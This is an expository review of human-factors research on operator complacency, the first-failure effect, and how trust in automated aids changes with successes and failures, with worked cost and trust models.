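Neville Moray, who had led the pasteurization research, and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged this whole line of work in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They argued that a missed failure does not show that the operator was complacent. Nobody can look at everything at once, so a good operator checks each source of information according to how often something goes wrong there and how much it matters. If a source almost never needs attention, the operator should check it rarely, and some failures will occur between checks even if the operator does everything right.

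On this view, complacency means checking less often than the best strategy requires. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher must know what that strategy is and how often the operator checked. The researcher can't work out either from the number of missed failures. By the same standard, an operator can also make the opposite error of checking a good system too often and neglecting other work.

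A small example shows how much checking can reasonably fall. Suppose an operator must visit a controller to see whether it is working, and each visit costs $1 of the operator's time. A failed controller spoils $200 of product an hour until the operator notices. If the operator visits every *T* hours, a failure lasts on average for half that interval before the next visit. The expected cost is then:

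cost per hour = 1/*T* + failures per hour × 200 × *T*/2

As visits become rarer, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when *T* is the square root of 0.01 divided by the number of failures per hour.

| | Controller that fails once in 100 hours | Controller that fails once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between visits | 1 hour | 10 hours |
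| Average time before the operator notices a failure | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average loss per failure | $100 | $1,000 |
| Total cost per hour | $2.00 | $0.20 |

A controller that fails a hundred times less often warrants a tenth as many visits. If the better controller had been spoiling product for nine hours, an investigator would probably blame the operator for complacency, even though the operator was following the cheapest schedule. Hourly visits would have raised the total cost about fivefold, to $1.01 an hour.

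The example assumes that the operator knows the failure rate, but a real operator has only the controller's record. After 100 hours without a failure, a cautious operator might assume that the controller fails about once every 100 hours. The best interval between checks would then be one hour. By the same rule, it would be two hours after 400 clean hours, and would reach ten hours only after 10,000, which is more than a year of continuous operation. A clean record therefore justifies less checking, but the interval should grow only with the square root of the record's length. An operator who moved to ten-hour intervals after two weeks without a failure would be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

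Underestimating the failure rate also costs more than overestimating it. If the operator visits every ten hours but the controller actually fails once in 100 hours, the cost is $10.10 an hour, which is $8.10 more than necessary. Visiting the better controller every hour wastes only $0.81 an hour.

The objection is particularly strong against the 1993 task. A malfunction stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant who wanted to catch every failure had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or 60 times per block. Those 60 looks would catch two failures with the better monitor, or one for every 30 looks, compared with one for about every nine looks with the poorer monitor. Looking half as often would catch about half as many failures, so the number of looks per failure would stay the same. With the better monitor, looking is therefore worthwhile only if missing a malfunction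 is worse than interrupting steering 30 times, and the experimenters had not said whether it was.

Participants were told to focus on steering and fuel now that the monitoring was automated, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Someone who followed the first instruction closely would rarely look at the gauges and would miss most failures.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

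The best evidence for complacency in the 1993 task is that people in the alternating-reliability condition caught far more failures than people in the constant condition, yet steered and managed fuel about as well. If extra checking didn't interfere with the other tasks, as this suggests, people in the constant condition should have done it too. However, a group of 24 is too small to rule out modest interference, and steering errors may not capture all the effort of checking.

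An optimal checker would also have looked more often when the monitor failed seven times per block than when it failed twice, provided the extra catches were worth the extra checking. The two constant levels produced similar results, which is hard to reconcile with optimal checking unless participants thought neither level justified the effort. The advantage of alternation less clearly counts against optimal checking, because people have more to learn from looking again when the monitor may have changed since they last looked.

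Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best strategy by assigning costs to the ways participants could divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as periods without failures accumulate. The result only partly supports Moray and Inagaki, because the participants were not following the best strategy.

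Eye tracking can show how often people look at the gauges, which detection rates cannot. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students with the two most reliable alarms spent a small and steady share of their time looking at the gauges. Those with the least reliable alarm looked at them more and more, much like those with no alarm. When students estimated how reliable their alarm was, they rated the 87.5% alarm at 80% and the 93.75% alarm at 87% on average. Because they underestimated the alarms, overconfidence is unlikely to explain why they checked less in this case.

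The eye-tracking results from *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* are evidence against the idea that reliability weakens checking. Each participant watched three displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and divided their attention about equally among them, although the 70% display failed six times as often as the 95% one. If participants had matched their checking closely to the risk, they would have looked most at the 70% display. A simple account of complacency would predict that they neglected the 95% display, but they did not. They may not have learned how reliable each display was, or may have found it easier to scan all three in turn.

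A more decisive experiment would set penalties for missed failures and for lapses in the other tasks, and tell participants what they are. The researchers could calculate the best rate of checking beforehand and compare it with the rate an eye tracker recorded. Halfway through, they could announce that the penalty for a miss was now ten times as large. People who had been checking rarely for good reason should immediately start checking more often, while complacent operators would carry on much as before. The eye tracker would also show whether people had looked straight at a shifted pointer and still not responded. Checking more often would not prevent such misses, and Moray and Inagaki's argument does not justify them.

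People may also be less likely to notice when a system with a good record gets slightly worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyzes data from 60 people whose decision aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then, in some conditions, lost 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. When the loss was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90%. Yet a five-point loss should be easier to notice in that aid, because it raises the number of errors by half, compared with a fifth for an aid that starts at 75%. People may have checked the better aid less. Or they may have waited for a certain number of errors before reporting a failure, which would have led to fewer reports for the better aid even if they had checked both equally.

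## What the first failure does after a clean record

An operator who has almost stopped checking a system may handle its first failure badly and may also trust the system much less afterwards. Researchers call both of these the "first-failure effect", but one can happen without the other. Someone who overlooks the failure may go on trusting the system, like the people in the search-feed experiment who never noticed its errors. Someone else may catch the failure in time to prevent harm, yet lose confidence in the system.

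Researchers test the first claim by checking whether people notice a failure or accept wrong advice. They test the second by measuring trust ratings and later reliance. Both tests require a later failure for comparison. For example, about half of the busy participants in Molloy and Parasuraman's engine-monitoring task caught its only failure, but nobody knows how they would have handled another.

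### A diagnostic aid for a simulated spacecraft

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) made this comparison in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled the air in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, a red light came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

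The students practised for several hours. The experimenters told them the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid was always right during practice.

In the first of two experiments, 42 students each used one of three versions of the aid. Every version gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Another 14 students had no aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not unusually hard. Because the aid failed only once, this experiment could not compare a first failure with a second.

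In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 88 students into four groups of 22. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis, and for two of the groups the session also began with one.

| Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
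| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students seeing their first failure, 20% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those seeing their second. This is good evidence for the first claim because the final failure came at the same point in the session whether or not students had seen one before. However, only 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. If one fewer had done so at a first failure and one more at a second, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

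Twice as many students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones as after 20. The groups are too small to show that a longer clean record makes the first failure less dangerous, but the result doesn't support the idea that the risk keeps growing, at least between half an hour and two hours of use.

Some students accepted the wrong diagnosis even though they had checked it. As soon as each student decided, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Six of the 11 who accepted the diagnosis had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.

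The first experiment had a similar result. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down. A supervisor who saw only their click logs would have thought these 11 students were careful.

### How far trust fell and how it recovered

Manzey and colleagues tracked how much the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses trusted the aid. Students rated the aid on a 10-point scale before each of four half-hour blocks and again at the end.

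Among participants with no early failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks, which took two hours. After a single wrong diagnosis at the end, trust fell to slightly below its starting level.

Trust dropped sharply among participants whose session began with a failure, and it was still clearly lower after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure reduced trust again, though by less than the first.

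Manzey and colleagues estimate that after the early failure, it took about 20 correct diagnoses for the students' trust to return to its own starting level. That number is approximate, because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15. By then, the group with no early failure trusted the aid more than it had at the start.

Recovery was much slower than in Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant. Their equation implies that trust is almost back to normal after five good trials, or about half an hour. This difference may be because a pump's output provides evidence all the time, whereas the students learned about the aid only when a fault occurred.

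The second failure's smaller effect fits the claim that first failures reduce trust the most, but it could also mean that trust had not fully recovered, so students had less of it to lose. Even in Lee and Moray's equation, which treats first failures like any others, the largest fault lowers trust by 5.4 points when trust starts at 9.1 and by 5.0 points when it starts at 8.1. On the other hand, students rated their trust only after five correct diagnoses had followed the early failure, so its immediate effect was probably larger than the ratings show.

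### Checking after trust has recovered

The early failure also made students check more. Those who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among those who had not, so they skipped about a third as many. The difference lasted the full two hours, even as trust recovered.

*Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, explains the results with two feedback loops. In the first, people check less and less as long as nothing seems to go wrong. A failure starts the second, which runs in the opposite direction, and the failure's effect on checking seems to outlast its effect on trust. The results support only part of this account, because students who had experienced no failure did not check significantly less from block to block.

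Other experiments suggest that this pattern does not always hold. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people's performance with an AI system returned to its earlier level after a period of errors, and they reported relying on it as much as before, but their trust did not recover. The drop in AI errors would partly explain the recovery in performance, but it less easily explains the recovery in reported reliance.

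Extra checking can also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs visibly failed the tests provided, and others had a defect that the tests missed. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

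Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Overall, participants resolved about 39% of the hidden defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Hours of training had taught the life-support students which readings could expose a wrong diagnosis, but a programmer who becomes more careful after a failure still has to work out where the next defect might be.

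### Failures during training

If a first failure is more dangerous than a second, a trainer can arrange for the first to happen where it does no harm. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this idea in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), using essentially the same life-support task and letting only some trainees see the aid fail during training. Manzey and colleagues report that trainees who had never seen it fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses later without checking them properly.

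Seeing failures reduced this tendency but did not remove it. Across the whole experiment, 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and those who did had generally checked too little. More checking should therefore prevent some errors, but not all of them, because 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis in the two 2012 experiments had opened every reading they needed. Training that only gets people to open more readings does not help those who look at a reading without taking it in.

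Warnings alone seem less effective than direct experience. Every student in the 2012 experiments had heard that the aid could be wrong, yet 43% in the first experiment and 20% in the second accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Direct experience may show people what a wrong diagnosis looks like and also convince them that it can happen.

Training with failures also has a drawback. The early failure in the 2012 experiment made students less likely to accept wrong advice, but it also kept their trust lower for at least an hour. Some operators who are free to switch the aid off might do so and miss its correct diagnoses. The students had to keep using it, so the experiment does not show how often that would happen.

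### Early and late failures

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, varied when failures happened. In the main experiment, 120 people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an alarm that warned of obstacles such as deer. They could check the alarm by holding down the space bar to look out of the window, but could not do their other task, manual tracking, at the same time. The system made 11 errors in 240 events over an hour. Depending on the group, the errors were spread across the hour or concentrated in its first or second half.

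The psychologist Christopher Wickens and a colleague argued in 2002 that a long period of perfect performance raises expectations, so that the first error has a large effect. Sanchez found partial support for this. When the first error came after 30 perfect minutes, noticeably more people looked out of the window right afterwards. The first error had no clear effect in the other two groups, and later errors did not produce sudden changes in any group. Sanchez suggests that people who saw errors early had not yet come to expect much from the system. Many of them were already looking out of the window in the first minute.

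People's final trust ratings were lower if the errors had been recent. This makes it hard to compare early and late failures with a single final questionnaire. A late failure may appear more damaging only because trust has had less time to recover.

In each session, people who had seen only false alarms met a missed obstacle as the last error, and vice versa. Across this experiment and a smaller one with farmers, only 17 of 140 participants (12%) caught the last error, compared with 54% for the other errors. They had already seen the system fail about ten times, so knowing that it could fail did not protect them. The last error came at a time when they had learned not to look out of the window.

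This result suggests that people handle a failure badly when they do not expect that kind of failure, whether or not it is the first. It also suggests that trainees who see only one kind of failure may become worse at catching another.

A failure does not always reduce trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block without errors and rose after the block with failures, which surprised the researchers. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, nurses and other clinicians lost trust in an AI adviser over one series of cases, but their trust stayed fairly stable over another. The researchers attribute the difference to which cases the clinicians saw, how convincing the advice looked and where in the series the errors came.

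Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, give another reason not to generalize too far from control-room experiments. They argue that robots often work in open, changing surroundings, and that researchers need to adapt methods developed for industrial plants. Their participants operated a robot in difficult scenarios that forced them to use its automatic functions while its reliability changed.

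### Aids that improve or get worse

Failures can also become gradually more or less common. In a 2024 paper, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with an automated aid recommending an answer. The task was hard because the colours were split 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

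In the group whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly, then declined after a delay. Trust also declined in the group whose aid improved, even though these participants gave more correct answers as the aid got better. In a second experiment with 49 people, the aid started at 70% and reached 100% by the fourth block of 50 trials. Trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that trust cannot easily recover after a very poor start. Their trust ratings cast some doubt on this explanation. In the first block, people who used the 70% aid trusted it less than people who used the 50% aid trusted theirs, so the poorer aid did not make a worse first impression. The researchers also tested the two starting levels in separate experiments instead of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

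The participants also could not tell which answers were right, so they could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with what they thought they saw. Suppose someone would be right on 70% of the images without help. An aid that was right 50% of the time would agree with that person on half the images, while a perfect aid would agree on only 70%. The perfect aid would seem wrong to that person on the other 30%.

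Two follow-up experiments with 80 people each tested parts of this explanation. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. One group's aid improved over time and the other's got worse, but trust stayed about the same in both groups. Participants became more likely to switch to the aid's answer as it improved and less likely as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

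In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Those who began with a perfectly reliable aid trusted it more throughout the experiment than those who began with a 50% reliable aid, and average trust did not change significantly from block to block in either group. Lack of feedback therefore cannot fully explain why trust did not follow reliability.

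This last experiment also counts against a strong version of the second claim. The aid first failed after 50 correct recommendations, and participants could see that it had been wrong, but their trust showed no sustained fall. However, the stakes were low because participants were judging colours online for a small payment. The life-support students, by contrast, were in charge of a system they had spent hours learning to run.

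### Noticing that reliability has dropped

People who notice a failure still have to decide whether it was a chance error or a sign that the system has got worse. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with a decision aid that lost reliability without warning. They pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable than it was in training. The table shows the chance that a typical participant reported a drop within 100 trials, calculated from the paper's curves for no drop and for drops larger than the small ones already described.

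| Actual drop in reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 percentage points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 percentage points | 91% | 94% |

People whose aid had started at 75% had a 50% chance of reporting a drop of 2.5 points, while those whose aid had started at 90% had the same chance only when the drop reached 4.6 points. But people with the 75% aid also reported a drop much more often when there had been none. Those with the 90% aid were slower to conclude that anything was wrong, but they were right more often when they did.

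More time made drops easier to detect at both starting levels. After only 20 trials, the drop needed for a 50% chance of a report was more than 15 points, and the two starting levels did not reliably differ. The advantage of the 75% aid for small drops became clear only after 80 trials.

Trust fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis in the life-support task, which seems hard to reconcile with this caution, but that aid had never been wrong before. Someone who had trained with a 90% reliable aid had already seen it make about six errors in 60 trials, so another one was nothing new.

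### Surprise or a lower estimate of reliability

The evidence that people handle first failures badly is stronger than the evidence that first failures reduce trust more than later ones do. The two effects may also have different causes.

Surprise may be one cause. People who don't expect a failure are attending to something else and have no response ready, which would explain why they handle it badly. This fits Sanchez's finding that 12% of participants caught the unexpected kind of error. The shock may also reduce trust for a while, regardless of what people conclude about the system.

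The other possible cause is that a failure lowers people's estimate of the system's reliability. This can explain why they lose trust after the first failure and check more carefully before the second, but not why they handle the first one badly, because the estimate changes only afterwards.

Suppose an observer estimates a system's failure rate by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its actual record. After 20 correct diagnoses, the estimate is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. A failure raises it to 8.7%. Twenty more correct diagnoses bring it back down to 4.7%, and a second failure raises it to 6.8%. The first failure therefore adds about four percentage points and the second about two, even though nothing in the calculation represents shock.

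The two explanations make different predictions about longer records. For the same observer, a first failure after 200 correct diagnoses would raise the estimate only from 0.5% to 1.0%. If trust followed this estimate, a first failure would do less damage after a longer clean record. Surprise should have the opposite effect, because a failure becomes more unexpected as the record grows. Neither prediction has been tested well, because the longest clean record in these experiments lasted about two hours.

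The calculation also assumes that the system has stayed the same. If a failure is a sign that something has broken, the earlier record is a poor guide to what will happen next, and a large loss of trust may be reasonable even after thousands of successes. Sanchez suggested that this was why experienced farmers checked alarms more than other participants did. Farm machines rarely make errors unless they are damaged, so the farmers might have taken any error as a sign of permanent damage. But the farmers rated the system as no less reliable than the other participants did. Sanchez's alternative explanation, that farmers know how expensive a collision can be, fits this result better.

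In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. A success affected their judgement as much when it came right after a failure as when it didn't, and they came to see the robot as reliable again if it eventually succeeded. This fits an estimate that changes with each result better than it fits a lasting shock. The slow recovery in the life-support task fits such an estimate less well, though those students had to act on the aid's advice, while the robot's viewers only watched.

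Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling participants beforehand exactly how often the aid fails. If participants believed the stated rate, one failure would give them little reason to change their estimate, so any sharp loss of trust would have to come from something else, such as surprise. The students in the life-support study knew only that the aid was imperfect, so after its first wrong diagnosis they had good reason to wonder how many more there would be.

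## How much one success or one failure counts

Lee and Moray's operators saw two pump faults in 50 experimental trials, and the life-support students saw one or two wrong diagnoses. So few failures make it hard to tell how much a typical one lowers trust, or whether the loss depends on what else happened in the trial. Yang and colleagues' experiment had many more failures, up to 12 in 40 trials.

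### Forty picture-recognition trials

Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, so that the pictures were no longer fresh in their minds. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they could keep or change their answer. They learned whether their final answer was right and, because there were only two options, could tell whether the aid had been right too. Finally, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

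The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how reliable it was. The table shows the average change in trust from one trial to the next. It leaves out cases in which people abandoned an answer the aid agreed with, because these were very rare.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
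| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trials that differ only in the aid's advice give the fairest comparison. When both of the participant's answers were right, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. When both were wrong, the ratio was about 2.6. Researchers call this larger effect of a single failure than of a single success *negativity bias*. Earlier experiments had found it with rare failures, which might stand out because they are rare. Yang and colleagues found it even though up to 30% of the advice was wrong.

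### The outcome and the person's own ability

Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led participants to give up a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues see this as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, since the advice was equally wrong in both cases. But people may also follow advice more readily when they already trust the aid, and so have more trust to lose. When the advice was right, the final outcome made no clear difference to trust.

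The change in trust also depended on the participant's own first answer. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points if it corrected a mistake and by 1.2 if the participant had already been right. When the final answer was wrong, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant had first been right and by 4.2 if they had first been wrong, although this last difference could be due to chance.

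Yang and colleagues count this as another bias, but it is easier to defend than outcome bias. An aid proves useful when it corrects a mistake, but adds nothing when it agrees with an answer that was already right. The result also complicates Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, because a skilled operator, who needs more trust in a machine before handing over control, may also gain that trust more slowly.

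### The reliability at which trust breaks even

These numbers imply a level of reliability below which trust falls on average. Suppose successes add 1.2 points and failures remove 3.7. If *r* is the aid's reliability, trust rises on average only when

*r* × 1.2 > (1 − *r*) × 3.7

which means that *r* must be above about 76%. These figures fit a person whose own answers are always right and who never changes them. For a person who is always wrong at first and always follows the aid, the figures are +1.9 and −4.2, and the break-even point is about 69%. An aid that is right 72% of the time would slowly lose the expert's trust and gain the beginner's.

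After the last trial, trust averaged 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. The size of the individual changes did not differ significantly between these groups. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the gaps in final trust to the number of failures each group saw.

Trust cannot keep changing in fixed steps for long, though. With steps of +1.2 after a success and −3.7 after a failure, trust in the 90% aid would rise by 71 points every 100 trials and soon reach the top of the scale, while trust in the 70% aid would eventually reach zero. The 40 trials took most participants about nine minutes, which is too short to show how trust changes over longer use.

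### Trust levels off

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, asked 21 people to sort good drinking glasses from faulty ones using four simulated quality monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Participants used each monitor for 30 glasses. They could not see a glass until they had decided, so they could not rely on their own skill at spotting faults.

Trust in the perfect monitor reached its maximum after 13 glasses and stayed there. Trust in the others settled after about 20 to 26 glasses. By the end, average trust rose almost exactly in line with the monitors' accuracy. As people became more familiar with a monitor, their trust in it changed more slowly.

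A monitor that was right only 90% of the time would have about a one-in-four chance of getting all 13 glasses right, so participants gave their highest ratings before they could rule out a much worse monitor. However, they rated trust on a seven-point scale, and a 7 did not necessarily mean that they expected no failures. Everyone also used the perfect monitor first, so they had nothing to compare it with.

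In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) proposed a model in which trust levels off in this way. They tested it on ratings from 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. A detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped the participants find the threats, and the participants rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials.

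The model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experience and *b* for bad experience:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to *b*. Each person has their own w_s and w_f, and their own starting values of *a* and *b*, which represent their attitude before they have seen the system do anything. The model treats trust as a random quantity between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, and this formula gives its average. The earlier estimate based on one imaginary success and one imaginary failure is the special case in which w_s, w_f and the starting values of *a* and *b* all equal 1.

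The formula also shows where trust ends up. After *n* trials with a system of reliability *r*, there have been about *rn* successes and (1 − *r*)*n* failures. The total *a* has grown by *rn* × w_s and *b* by (1 − *r*)*n* × w_f. When *n* is large, the starting values hardly matter, and *n* cancels out:

long-run trust = *r* × w_s / (*r* × w_s + (1 − *r*) × w_f)

If successes and failures have equal weight, long-run trust equals reliability. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, which make long-run trust lower than reliability.

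| Reliability | Long-run trust, equal weights | Long-run trust, weights of 20 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.975 |

The extra weight on failures lowers trust by 22 points on a 100-point scale for the system that succeeds 70% of the time, but by less than two points for the one that succeeds 99% of the time. Someone who weights failures more heavily than successes will still come to trust a system that rarely fails.

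The difference may matter more for checking than for ratings. If trust of 0.975 means that a person expects 2.5% of trials to fail, they expect about 2.5 times as many failures as a 99% reliable system produces. If they followed the square-root rule for the best interval between checks, they would check about 1.6 times as often as necessary.

### A failure after a short or a long record

The model predicts that a failure lowers trust less after a longer run of successes. Suppose a person starts with invented values of *a* = 60 and *b* = 40, so that trust is 0.60, and the weights are again 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Five successes raise *a* to 160, while 100 successes raise it to 2,060. A failure then raises *b* from 40 to 90 in both cases, which lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.64 after five successes but only from 0.98 to 0.96 after 100.

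| | Failure after 5 successes | Failure after 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the failure | 0.80 | 0.981 |
| Trust after the failure | 0.64 | 0.958 |
| Fall in trust | 0.16 | 0.023 |
| Successes needed to regain the earlier level | 10 | 129 |

The long record reduces the loss of trust because one failure is a small part of a large total, but it makes full recovery slower. The failure has multiplied *b* by 2.25, so *a* must grow by the same factor for trust to return to its earlier level. That takes 10 successes if *a* is 160 and 129 if *a* is 2,060. A person who has had a long, good experience with the system would therefore lose little trust after a failure but need many successes to regain all of it.

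In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) showed people videos of a robot arm clearing bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table. They found signs that people with higher trust lost more of it when the robot failed. In later experiments in which the robot always succeeded, they also saw signs that early successes raised trust more than later ones.

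In Guo and Yang's model, the fall in trust after a failure is proportional to current trust and shrinks as total experience grows. Because trust cannot rise above 1 but experience can grow without limit, the effect of experience must eventually outweigh the effect of higher trust. In Chen and colleagues' model, the change depends on current trust but not on the amount of experience behind it. When they looked for the order of tasks that would maximize trust, their model favoured trying the risky wine glass first, because a failure could do more damage after trust had grown. They used only five objects, so their data could not show the effect of a hundred successes.

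### Where negativity bias comes from

In Guo and Yang's model, a failure can change trust more than a success even if a person gives them equal weight. If trust is 0.75, the person has counted three times as much good experience as bad. Another failure changes that proportion more than another success would because it adds to the smaller total. With equal weights, the fall from a failure is trust/(1 − trust) times the rise from a success, which is three times as large when trust is 0.75. When trust is below 0.5, a success has the larger effect.

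Participants in the picture-recognition task ended with average trust between about 57 and 82. At those levels, if successes and failures had equal weight, a failure would move trust between 1.3 and 4.4 times as much as a success. Yang and colleagues observed ratios within that range, about 2.6 and 3.1. Much of the negativity bias in their experiment may therefore reflect how high trust already was rather than a special sensitivity to failure.

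Some evidence suggests that failures affect trust more than successes do. With equal weights, average trust would have approached the aid's reliability in the long run, but it ended below that level in all three groups. Guo and Yang also found that failures had the larger weight for most of their participants. However, a gap between trust and reliability is weak evidence by itself, because someone who rates their trust at 57 out of 100 may not expect the aid to be right 57% of the time.

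### The model and the falls seen after clean records

In the life-support experiment, one wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones lowered trust to slightly below its starting level. The illustrative weights predict a less severe drop. Starting from 0.60, trust would rise to 0.92 after 20 successes and fall only to 0.84 after the failure.

A failure would have to weigh about 13 times as much as a success to bring trust back down to 0.60 in one step. The same weight would explain the results for the other group of students, who saw a failure first and needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their starting level of trust. In both groups, one failure roughly cancelled 20 successes. The model can therefore describe this experiment, but only if failures weigh much more than they did in Guo and Yang's illustration.

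Even with that weight, a failure would lower trust less after a long record of successes. Trust would fall from 0.98 to 0.87 if the failure came after 100 successes, and from 0.80 to 0.34 if it came after five. But the model leaves out surprise, which could make this difference smaller.

In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants' trust in a bathing robot fell when it first made errors, then returned almost to its original level although the errors continued. In Guo and Yang's model, trust would rebound only if errors became less common. The recovery is a hint that surprise plays a part. Participants may have been startled by the first errors and then learned that the errors did no harm, but the researchers say the cause is unclear.

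The model also omits the severity of errors and the order of events. Because *a* and *b* are simple totals, 13 successes and one failure produce the same final trust in any order. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people judge 14 images with an AI classifier that raised one false alarm at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, or none at all. Some of the false alarms were serious and others minor. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy, so simple totals are not enough to predict it.

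Researchers disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one robot study in which a failure at the end of a task did the most damage and another in which severe errors at the beginning did. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project summary, reports that users lose more trust after early errors and generally forgive later ones. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) concludes that a good first impression keeps people from giving up on a system when it errs, while a bad one can cause lasting distrust.

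Some of this disagreement may arise because people who stop using a system after an early failure never see the successes that might have restored their trust. Guo and Yang's participants could not choose what they saw, because the detector gave a result on every trial.

The model also assumes that the system's reliability never changes, that a person learns immediately whether the system succeeded, and that only the person's own experience affects trust. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and several robots, predicted trust more accurately than a version that used only direct experience. So a colleague's bad experience with a machine can lower a person's trust in it, even if that person has had only good experiences with it.

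### How well the model predicts ratings

Guo and Yang tested their model on one participant at a time. They used data from the other 38 to learn which starting values and weights were common, then adjusted the model to the participant being tested, using that person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that.

Guo and Yang's model had an average prediction error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series equation and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek. Guo and Yang credit the improvement mainly to the way their model's predicted trust levels off. Most participants' trust varied at first and then settled, but in the other two models a failure has much the same effect late in the session as early on.

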